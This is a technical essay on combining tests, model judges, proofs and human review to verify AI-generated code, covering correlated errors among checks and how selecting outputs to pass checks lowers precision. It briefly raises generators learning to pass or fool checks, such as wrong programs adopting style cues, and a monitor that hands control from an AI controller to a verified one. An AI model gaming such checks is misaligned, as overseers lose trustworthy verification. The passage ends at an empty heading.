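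The left side is 0.0945 when the tests are paired with either judge and 0.0756 when the two judges are paired. If p is 0.3, these values imply that T − F is 0.75 for the tests and 0.60 for each judge. The tests accept 42.5% of all candidates, so their T is 0.95 and their F is 0.20. The calculation needs p but no labels for individual candidates. The equations would also hold if all three differences were negative, so the method relies on the assumption that most checks are better than guessing.

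Before making these estimates, Weaver converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1, then uses a small labelled set to estimate p and choose the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts. It also drops checks that accept or reject nearly everything, unless nearly all the responses are correct or nearly all are wrong. It then fits the equations to the remaining checks, calculates the odds for each response and submits the response with the highest odds.

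In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The 33 checks were open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some were judges, and others were *reward models*, which developers train to score responses according to human preferences. The labelled data covered about 1% of the questions, or five to ten from each set.

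| How the system chose a response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most frequent answer | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Always choosing a correct response if there is one | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first response and always choosing the best one. It also slightly outperformed a single response from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model at the time, which scored 86.7%.

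The table exaggerates the benefit of the weights, because the unweighted average used fewer checks than Weaver. When both methods used the same checks, Weaver's advantage was between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points. In a separate comparison, dropping checks with extreme acceptance rates also raised Weaver's average from 79.4% to 85.2%.

Weaver was less successful with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and no checking model had more than 8 billion parameters, choosing the most frequent answer gave 57.2% accuracy and Weaver gave 70.0%. The pool contained a correct response to 97.4% of the questions, so Weaver achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

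Running dozens of large models on every response takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. Their paper says in one place that the small model keeps 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and in another that it keeps 98.2%. They report that it reduces the computation for checking by 99.97%. The saving is about 97% when counting the computation for generating the responses too. They trained the small model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the results don't show that it would work on a different kind of task.

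Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes judges make mistakes independently. If two judges share a mistake, they agree more often, and that agreement raises the equations' estimates of both judges' accuracy.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A probability of 87.4% doesn't determine whether to accept the candidate. That depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

Suppose a false accept costs nine times as much as a false reject, and let q be the probability that the candidate is correct. Accepting it has an expected cost of 9(1 − q), and rejecting it has an expected cost of q. Accepting is cheaper only if

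q > 9(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 90%. *Maestro Order* uses a threshold of this kind, known as Chow's rule, and abstains or moves to a more expensive check when the probability is too low.

A candidate that passes both the tests and the judge falls just short of the acceptance threshold. Accepting it has an expected loss of 1.14 and rejecting it 0.87, so the team should reject it or refer it to a person. If a false accept were only five times as bad as a false reject, the threshold would be 83%, and the team should accept the candidate.

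More evidence could also move the candidate above 90%. A third independent check would need a T/F of only about 1.3, so even a poor judge might be enough. A result this close to the threshold calls for caution, because a small error in the assumed rates, or some dependence between the checks, could reverse the decision.

### Referral to a person when checks disagree

A common rule accepts a candidate if every check passes it, rejects it if every check fails it, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. In the example, the tests and the judge give different verdicts on 301 candidates, 56 of which are correct. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the team accepts 298 correct candidates and 35 wrong ones.

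Those 35 are the candidates that both checks wrongly accepted, so no reviewer reads them. Whether this matters depends on the costs. Keep the ratio of nine to one, and suppose that each review costs a fifth as much as a false reject:

| Rule | Reviews | False accepts | False rejects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if both accept, otherwise reject | 0 | 35 | 58 | 373 |
| Refer disagreements | 301 | 35 | 2 | 377 |
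| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Refer if both accept, otherwise reject | 277 | 0 | 58 | 113 |
| Refer if the tests accept, otherwise reject | 425 | 0 | 15 | 100 |

Referring disagreements to the reviewer costs slightly more than having no reviews, and both rules cost more than rejecting everything. The reviewer spends half the review time on candidates that failed the tests, few of which are correct. The best rule in the table sends the reviewer every candidate that passes the tests. The judge then doesn't affect the decision, though it could still help the reviewer decide what to read first.

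When false accepts are less serious, referring disagreements to a reviewer may be sensible. Real reviewers also make mistakes, so the last two rules wouldn't eliminate false accepts.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines verdicts from tests, a judge and a person. A language model writes tests that pass on the existing code but fail on a proposed change. Such a failure may mean that the change has a bug, that the programmer intended the new behavior, or that the test is badly written.

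Two further kinds of check examine each failure. One looks for fixed patterns, such as a crash in the software that runs the tests, which suggests a false alarm. The other asks several language models how likely the failure is to reveal a bug and takes the median of their answers, so that one unusual answer doesn't dominate. Together, these checks rank the failures for human reviewers, who decide whether to contact the programmer.

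Discarding the failures that the models rated lowest reduced the reviewers' work by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that this missed no real bugs, but they couldn't confirm it for every discarded failure. They contacted programmers about 41 of the remaining failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious problems.

A precision of 8 in 41, or about 20%, can be high enough for deciding when to question a programmer, though it would be far too low for accepting code. There were about four false alarms for each real bug, so contacting programmers is worthwhile if missing a bug does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. Programmers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

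Becker and colleagues also account for the form of the question. A programmer can quickly say whether a value should have changed from true to false. Deciding whether a large data structure may list its items in a different order takes much longer, so the system requires higher confidence before showing that question.

### Should all the evidence become one score?

The safety case for a machine such as a self-driving car or drone may include proofs, test results, simulations and records from real use. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that these have fundamentally different strengths and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score".

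The small task shows one reason. Suppose someone proves that P2 never crashes. The proof is very strong evidence that P2 won't crash, but it doesn't show whether P2 returns the largest number. Wrong programs can be proved crash-free as easily as correct ones, so the proof's T/F for correctness may be close to 1. A team that gives it a large weight because proofs are reliable would accept P2 for the wrong reason. Vempaty and colleagues make a similar objection to reporting a single percentage of "verified" programs.

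A single score also hides the assumptions behind the evidence. If the team changes its compiler, a proof about the source code remains valid, but old test results may no longer apply. If the team has kept only a combined score, such as 87.4%, it can't tell which part to recalculate.

Someone must still decide whether to use the program. Every way of deciding implies some trade-off between the different kinds of evidence, and a calculation at least makes that trade-off visible. Safety engineers have long combined evidence to make such decisions. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses how two separate lines of argument affect confidence in one claim. Nešić et al. (2021) describe methods that calculate the degree of belief in a safety claim and treat the claim as true if the result exceeds a set threshold.

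In Zheng and colleagues' design, a monitor decides while the machine is running whether an AI controller may stay in charge or a simpler, verified controller should take over. Proofs determine which safety conditions the monitor enforces, and tests help set numerical limits, such as how much uncertainty to tolerate.

### Requiring evidence for every claim

The alternative is to list the claims that must be true, record which checks support each one, and accept a candidate only if every claim has enough support. *Combining software evidence* recommends a structured notation for such arguments. The notation can help developers work out what evidence they need and help reviewers check whether the full set meets the requirements.

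For the small task, suppose the user also needs the program to handle a list of a million numbers within a second:

| Claim | Supporting check | P2 (sum of absolute values) | P5 (correct but slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No element exceeds the result | Proof | Supported | Supported |
| The result is in the list | Proof | False for [5, 3, 7] | Supported |
| The program is fast enough | Timed test | Supported | Fails |
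| These claims describe what the user wants | Confirmation from the user | Supported | Supported |

Neither program is acceptable, and the table shows what is wrong with each. P5's proofs can't outweigh its failed timing test, as they might in a weighted sum, because the proofs and the test concern different claims. If a developer makes P5 faster, the new code needs new proofs and another timed test, but the user doesn't have to confirm the claims again.

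This method applies the all-must-accept rule to claims instead of checks. The odds calculation is still useful when several checks support the same claim. For instance, if two judges assess whether a program is readable, the team still has to combine their verdicts.

The table leaves out any claim that nobody thought to include. It can also make the overall evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a program needs five claims to be true and each has a probability of 97%. The general bounds in *Odds Law* put the probability that all five are true between 85% and 97%, depending on how the errors overlap. If the errors are independent, it is about 86%, so a team with a 90% threshold would have to refer or reject the program even though every claim in the table is well above 90%.

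## When different checks make the same mistakes

Requiring both the tests and the model judge to accept raised precision from 67.1% to 87.4% in the worked example. That calculation applied the judge's overall false accept rate of 25% to the 140 wrong candidates that had passed the tests, which left 35.

Those 140 may be harder for the judge to catch than typical wrong candidates, because a wrong program that passes the tests often contains a subtle mistake that a judge is also likely to miss. If the judge accepts 70% of the 140, 98 remain instead of 35, and precision is 242 / (242 + 98), or 71.2%.

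A team that measures each check separately can't distinguish these two cases. If the judge accepts 98 of the 140 wrong candidates that pass the tests and 77 of the 560 that fail them, its overall F is still 175/700, or 25%. But for a candidate that has passed the tests, the judge's acceptance now multiplies the odds of being correct by only 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2, instead of 3.4. Passing both checks would no longer meet even the 83% threshold, which applied when a false accept was considered five times as bad as a false reject.

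The team can check whether the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors by running the judge on wrong candidates that passed the tests. If it accepts 35 out of 50, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate on such candidates is 56% to 81%, which excludes the 25% expected if the errors were independent.

### The covariance formula

For a randomly chosen wrong candidate, let A₁ be 1 if check 1 accepts it and 0 if not, and define A₂ in the same way for check 2. The average of A₁ is F₁, and the average of A₂ is F₂. The product A₁A₂ is 1 only if both checks accept, so its average is the joint false accept rate, F₁₂. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

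F₁₂ = F₁F₂ + Cov(A₁, A₂).

In the example, F₁F₂ is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and F₁₂ is 98/700 = 0.14, so the covariance is 0.09. Independent errors have a covariance of zero. A negative covariance means each check tends to catch what the other misses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. They write the covariance as

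ρ√(F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. In the example, ρ is about 0.52. A team can therefore reduce joint mistakes by making the checks' errors less correlated or by making each check more accurate, but a change that improves one of these may worsen the other.

F₁₂ can't exceed the smaller of the individual error rates F₁ and F₂, which is 0.20 here. At that limit, the judge accepts all 140 wrong candidates that passed the tests, and precision falls to 63.4%. This is lower than with the tests alone, because the only candidates the judge rejects after they pass the tests are correct ones.

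Dependence matters even more when a rule combines many checks. Five independent judges with the example's error rates would reach 99.5% precision if all had to accept. Suppose instead that 5% of the wrong candidates fool every judge, and that the judges err independently on the rest, with each judge's overall F still at 25%. The five would then accept 133 correct candidates and about 35 wrong ones, a precision of 79%. More judges of this kind would still accept those 35 and would reject more of the correct candidates.

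### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied the same problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a well-known experiment from the 1980s, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

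Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the same gap in reasoning. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times. The first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson don't think the requirements were at fault, since an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in them. They also warn that their result concerns one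 small program and may not extend to others.

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why people who work separately can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if versions fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than that. Suppose no version fails on 90% of inputs, which are easy, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of the others. A typical version then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.01% of them, but the actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten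 times as high.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by two different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard. The probability that both versions fail together is then the product of their failure rates plus Cov(θ_A, θ_B), as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. This covariance can be negative. If method B had trouble only with inputs that are easy for method A, the two versions would never fail together.

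The same reasoning applies to checks, with wrong candidates in place of inputs and false accepts in place of failures. A program that goes wrong on 1 input in 10,000 is hard to catch with random tests, and a judge may also overlook the unusual case. A program with stored answers, like P4, is hard to catch with tests that use only the stored inputs, but a judge that reads the code can catch it easily. Two checks are therefore most useful together when they have trouble catching different kinds of mistakes.

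#### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original radar problem to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

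Voting still helped considerably, though less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Either way, another agent may not help if it reads the same text and makes the same mistake.

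In a larger study with more varied problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models attempted 224 programming problems in five languages. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That expected gain was calculated as if all tests of the same broad kind were equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects differences in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

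### Shared errors among language models

Model judges may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar text and by similar methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of model judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences as to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

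Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas a unanimous panel would almost never be wrong if the judges' errors were independent.

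These questions are a harsh test because people disagree about many of them. If all the models interpret a sentence reasonably but differently from most annotators, the study counts that as a shared error. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses, and the panel was much more accurate on that task.

The same pattern appears in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the agreement, since good models would all choose the correct option and be marked wrong. The vote also counted weak and strong models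 equally.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of three models that forecast the answers to 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, possibly on different questions, and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. These two factors probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

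*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. One possible reason, based on the difficulty model, is that models stop making mistakes on easy questions as they improve, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions that are hard for all of them. The joint error rate can still fall, because each model makes fewer mistakes.

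#### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring a joint false accept rate normally requires candidates that someone has labelled wrong. Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without labels by showing 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is false, so two models that both accept both claims must have made the same mistake. The joint false accept rate is at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

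Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The method detects the shared mistake in those 6 pairs because both models contradict themselves. It misses the other 4, where at least one model rejects the true claim and is therefore consistent but wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that the method detects little when models answer opposite claims consistently, even if they often make the same mistakes.

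A similar test works for programs when the requirement allows only one result for each input. P1 returns 9 for [9, 2] and P3 returns 2, so at most one of them is correct. If two judges each accept both programs, they share an error, even if nobody knows which program is wrong.

### When one model writes the code and its tests

A coding agent often writes a program and then writes tests for it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its tests may expect the same wrong result that the program produces, so the program passes.

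Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs the models had written, leaving out those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. They then had the same models write new tests under two conditions, either continuing the conversation in which the model had written the faulty program or starting a new one in which it saw only the task description.

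Tests written in the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. All five models did better without the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't remove the difference.

Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written after the code because, when they used an input on which the program misbehaved, they were more likely to have the correct expected output. This fits the earlier finding from *Nexus* that incorrect tests written by a model usually have a wrong expected output. The tests written from the description were often less likely to use an input on which the program misbehaved, and they didn't run more of the code or outnumber the tests written after it.

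A test writer in a new conversation is still the same model reading the same description, so it isn't independent. Tests written this way still missed about three quarters of the faults. Some were missed because the faults chosen were hard, so 75% isn't a normal miss rate.

The effect also occurs in real software. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects, each with a corrected version. One method was supposed to return true for two pieces of text with the same contents, even if they were stored in different formats. The faulty version returned false when the formats differed, and a model given this code wrote a test that expected false.

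Zhao and colleagues compared tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code with tests they wrote after seeing the corrected code:

| | Model sees faulty code | Model sees corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that accept the fault and reject the correction | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Tests that reject the fault and accept the correction | 2.98% | 8.51% |

When the models saw faulty code, more of their tests enforced the faulty behavior than exposed it. Most of the remaining tests either didn't distinguish the faulty code from the corrected code or failed for other reasons. Models that wrote the most useful tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misleading ones from faulty code, perhaps because they follow the code more accurately in both cases.

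A formal specification can have the same dependence if the model writes it from the same misreading as the program and the tests. Each check then accepts nearly all such programs, so F₁₂ in the covariance formula is close to its upper limit for them. The proof still rules out programs that fail to do what the model intended, but it doesn't rule out the model having intended the wrong thing.

### When more votes lower precision

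Majority voting assumes that most judges are right about most candidates. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which asking more judges does harm.

A randomly chosen judge accepts a given candidate with some probability q. If q is above one half, a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept the candidate, and if q is below one half, it is less likely. For example, a wrong answer that fools 70% of judges passes a majority vote of nine about 90% of the time, while one that fools 30% passes about 10% of the time.

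Let T₁ and F₁ now be the rates at which one randomly chosen judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates for a majority of k judges. Precision depends on the ratio T/F, so it falls exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Voting lowers precision when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Accepting more wrong answers doesn't by itself lower precision, since the acceptance of correct answers may grow by a larger factor.

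Iyengar tested this with eight model judges on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The two sets of questions, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), gave opposite results:

| Change from one judge's vote to a majority of nine votes | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 0.507 to 0.534 (about 5% higher) | 25% lower |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 0.931 to 0.955 (about 3% higher) | 7% higher |
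| Share of problems on which precision fell or rose | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |

(A majority can use nine votes from eight judges because each vote comes from a randomly chosen judge.)

The harm on MATH-500 was small. If 30% of the answers were correct, precision would fall from 44.0% to 43.4%. In Iyengar's measurements, the nine votes changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls mostly wasted money. On GPQA, the nine votes added 4.8 points when the system chose among 64 answers.

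The difference comes from how many judges accept each wrong answer. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges erred independently and each accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, only about 15% would have passed that many. A team can estimate in advance whether more votes will help by running several judges on a labelled sample and comparing the observed share with the share expected under independence. The result holds for that generator, those judges and that kind of problem.

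### A component that may be perfect

Multiplying two components' failure rates gives the wrong probability that both fail if some inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby show that a different multiplication is valid when one component might never fail.

One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody would claim it has no faults. The backup is much simpler, and engineers might reasonably argue that its design has none. Either system can shut down the reactor, so the reactor is in danger only if both fail in the same emergency.

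Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails in a randomly chosen emergency. Let p_B be the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. If the backup is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This product is valid because whether the backup is imperfect doesn't depend on the particular emergency. A failure of the main system suggests that the emergency is difficult, which would make an ordinary backup more likely to fail too. But it doesn't change whether the backup has a fault somewhere. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the pair fails in at most 1 in 100,000 emergencies.

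The argument treats both probabilities as known. In practice, people have to estimate them, and their estimates may depend on each other. For example, if the main system fails a test, they may start to doubt whether anyone understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for the probability of a mistake that affects both systems:

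P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B, approximately.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. C soon dominates the total as p_A and p_B fall. If both were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

Another rule, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It doesn't need the two estimates to be independent. If someone is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails in fewer than 1 in 100 million emergencies.

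Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as never failing in a way that matters for safety. A valid proof makes perfection more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.

The argument can apply to an acceptance rule that requires every check to accept, because either check can then stop a wrong candidate. Suppose a team uses the same specification for many candidates and believes there is a 5% chance that it would ever let a wrong one through. If the team also uses a judge whose F is 25%, the expected joint false accept rate is at most 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%, plus a term for mistakes common to both. This figure averages over a 95% chance that the true rate is zero and a 5% chance that it is as high as 25%.

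### One program with a proof and tests

The reactor has two systems running at once, so one can act when the other fails. A program that has a proof and has passed tests has two kinds of evidence but only one piece of code, and the tests can't take over if that code fails in use.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid for a single program. Littlewood and Rushby note that its probability of failure is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by its failure rate if it is imperfect. Passing tests changes the estimate of whether the program is imperfect, but doesn't supply a separate failure rate to multiply by, as a second system would.

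Suppose a team believes there is a 5% chance that a proof's claim doesn't carry over to practice, for example because the specification or the model of the machine is wrong. The program then passes 300 random tests. If such a flaw would cause a failure on a share x of inputs, a flawed program passes all the tests with probability (1 − x)³⁰⁰, while a sound one always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is present becomes

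0.05(1 − x)³⁰⁰ / (0.05(1 − x)³⁰⁰ + 0.95).

The result depends heavily on x:

| Inputs on which the flaw causes failure | Chance that a flawed program passes all 300 tests | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Chance of failure on the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.26% | About 1 in 39,000 |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 4.9% | About 1 in 206,000 |

In the first case, passing the tests makes the flaw about 19 times less likely. In the second, it provides almost no information, because a flawed program nearly always passes. It would take about 30,000 passed tests to reduce the chance of the rarer flaw to 0.26%.

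The last column shows that the program is less likely to fail on its next input when the flaw is harder to rule out, because rarer flaws are harder to rule out but do less harm in ordinary use. A rare flaw still matters in a system that handles very many inputs or that an attacker may target.

The calculation also assumes that the tests can expose the flaw. Suppose the specification misstates the requirement and the tests take their expected results from that same specification. The program then passes every test whether or not it does what the user wants, so its chance of passing all 300 is 1 rather than (1 − x)³⁰⁰. The chance of the flaw stays at 5% however many tests the program passes.

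### Ways to reduce dependence

The simplest measure is to hide the code from the person or model writing the tests. This accounts for the rise from 14% to 25% in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, and takes no extra work if a good description of the task exists. If there is no description, a team can have a model infer one from the code. Zhao and colleagues did this, then gave the test writer only the inferred description. The share of tests that exposed the fault rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the number of faulty methods with at least one such test rose from an average of 45 to 73 out of 318. Giving the test writer both the description and the code helped much less. An inferred description can still contain the bug, so it is a poor substitute for asking the user.

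People often suggest using models from different developers, but results have been mixed. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the gain that would have been possible if their errors were independent, compared with over 40% for groups in general. The model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so mixing models may be worthwhile when a team is already paying for several programs.

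Mixing model families helped less for judging claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a claim was true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint false accept rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the joint rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn far more from measuring the pairs it could use than from checking who made the models.

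Making each check more accurate can reduce shared mistakes even if the correlation between the checks' errors stays the same. Replacing the models' written answers with probes reduced the joint false accept rate from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes made fewer errors, though those errors were slightly more correlated. This result and those in which a single model beat a panel suggest spending money on one better judge before adding several weaker ones.

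Cleverer ways of combining votes have improved accuracy little so far. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from the pattern of agreement. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weights can reduce a bad judge's influence, but if every judge misses the same mistake, there is no dissenting vote to give more weight to.

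Combining checks that use different kinds of evidence is more promising. Jain and colleagues found that tests and a judge together chose software patches better than either did alone, so the two checks' mistakes can't have overlapped completely. Naziri and colleagues found no overlap between the compiler bugs caught by two fuzzers and those caught by an AI agent's property-based tests. Neither study measured a joint false accept rate, so neither shows how close its checks were to being independent.

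Differences between checks may not last. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine a trade-off in which testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to a model judge and a set of tests if a team improves both using the same list of past failures. Both would get better at catching the mistakes on the list, but other mistakes would remain hard for both to catch.

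People can also provide more independent evidence. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But human review is expensive, and people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A person is probably most useful for reviewing what the automatic checks share, such as the interpretation of the request, because one correction there can improve the tests, the specification and the judge's instructions.

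## What changes when outputs are selected or trained to pass

A team can measure a check's true accept rate (T) and false accept rate (F) on a random sample of a generator's outputs. The team may then use the check to choose among many attempts at the same problem, or to train the generator. Both uses favour whatever the check accepts, including the mistakes it misses, so the measured T and F may no longer apply.

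### Choosing at random among accepted samples

Suppose a system draws N samples for one task, checks each, and submits one that passes, chosen at random. If none pass, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that the system submits a correct answer.

Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and passes the check, and let s be the probability that a sample passes, whether or not it is correct:

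a = pT

s = pT + (1 − p)F.

If the samples are independent, the check rejects all N with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. A sample that passes is correct with probability a/s, which is the check's precision, however many other samples pass. Multiplying these two probabilities gives

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Now treat the thousand candidates in the worked example as samples for a single task. With p = 0.3, T = 0.95 and F = 0.20, a is 0.285 and s is 0.425:

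| Samples | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 62.8% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 66.8% | 32.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 67.1% | 32.9% |

Success levels off at 67.1%, the precision of the tests. Ten samples almost always include a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one about a third of the time. With a single sample, the tests lower the success rate from 30% to 28.5%, because they reject a few correct answers and there is no other attempt to submit.

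Submitting the first sample that passes gives the same chance of success as choosing at random among all those that pass. A system can therefore stop once a sample passes and use the rest of its budget for other tasks.

### When some tasks are harder than others

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that imperfect tests limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. The researchers used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to decide which outputs to accept, and much larger sets of tests to decide which were correct. For many weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

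They also found that submitted answers became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this effect even if each sample is independent. Suppose the generator solves half of the tasks 58% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its average is still 30%, and with one sample per task, the precision of the tests is still 67.1%. With unlimited samples, the system eventually submits an answer to every task. It is right on 86.8% of the easier tasks but only 8.8% of the harder ones, an average of 47.8%. T and F haven't changed, but the system now submits many more answers to hard tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong.

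In this example, after three rejections there is a 91% chance that the task is a hard one. The next sample for a hard task has a 1.9% chance of being correct and passing, and a 19.6% chance of being wrong and passing. Another attempt at a hard task is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong submission is less than about a tenth of the benefit from a correct one.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computation was free. If the harm is great enough, the best number is zero. The best number also depends on the model, because reliability fell much more slowly for some than for others.

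The wrong programs that passed were also less likely than correct ones to follow instructions about style, such as how to name variables. A style check might therefore provide some evidence about correctness, at least until generators learn to write wrong programs that follow such instructions.

### Choosing the top-scoring sample

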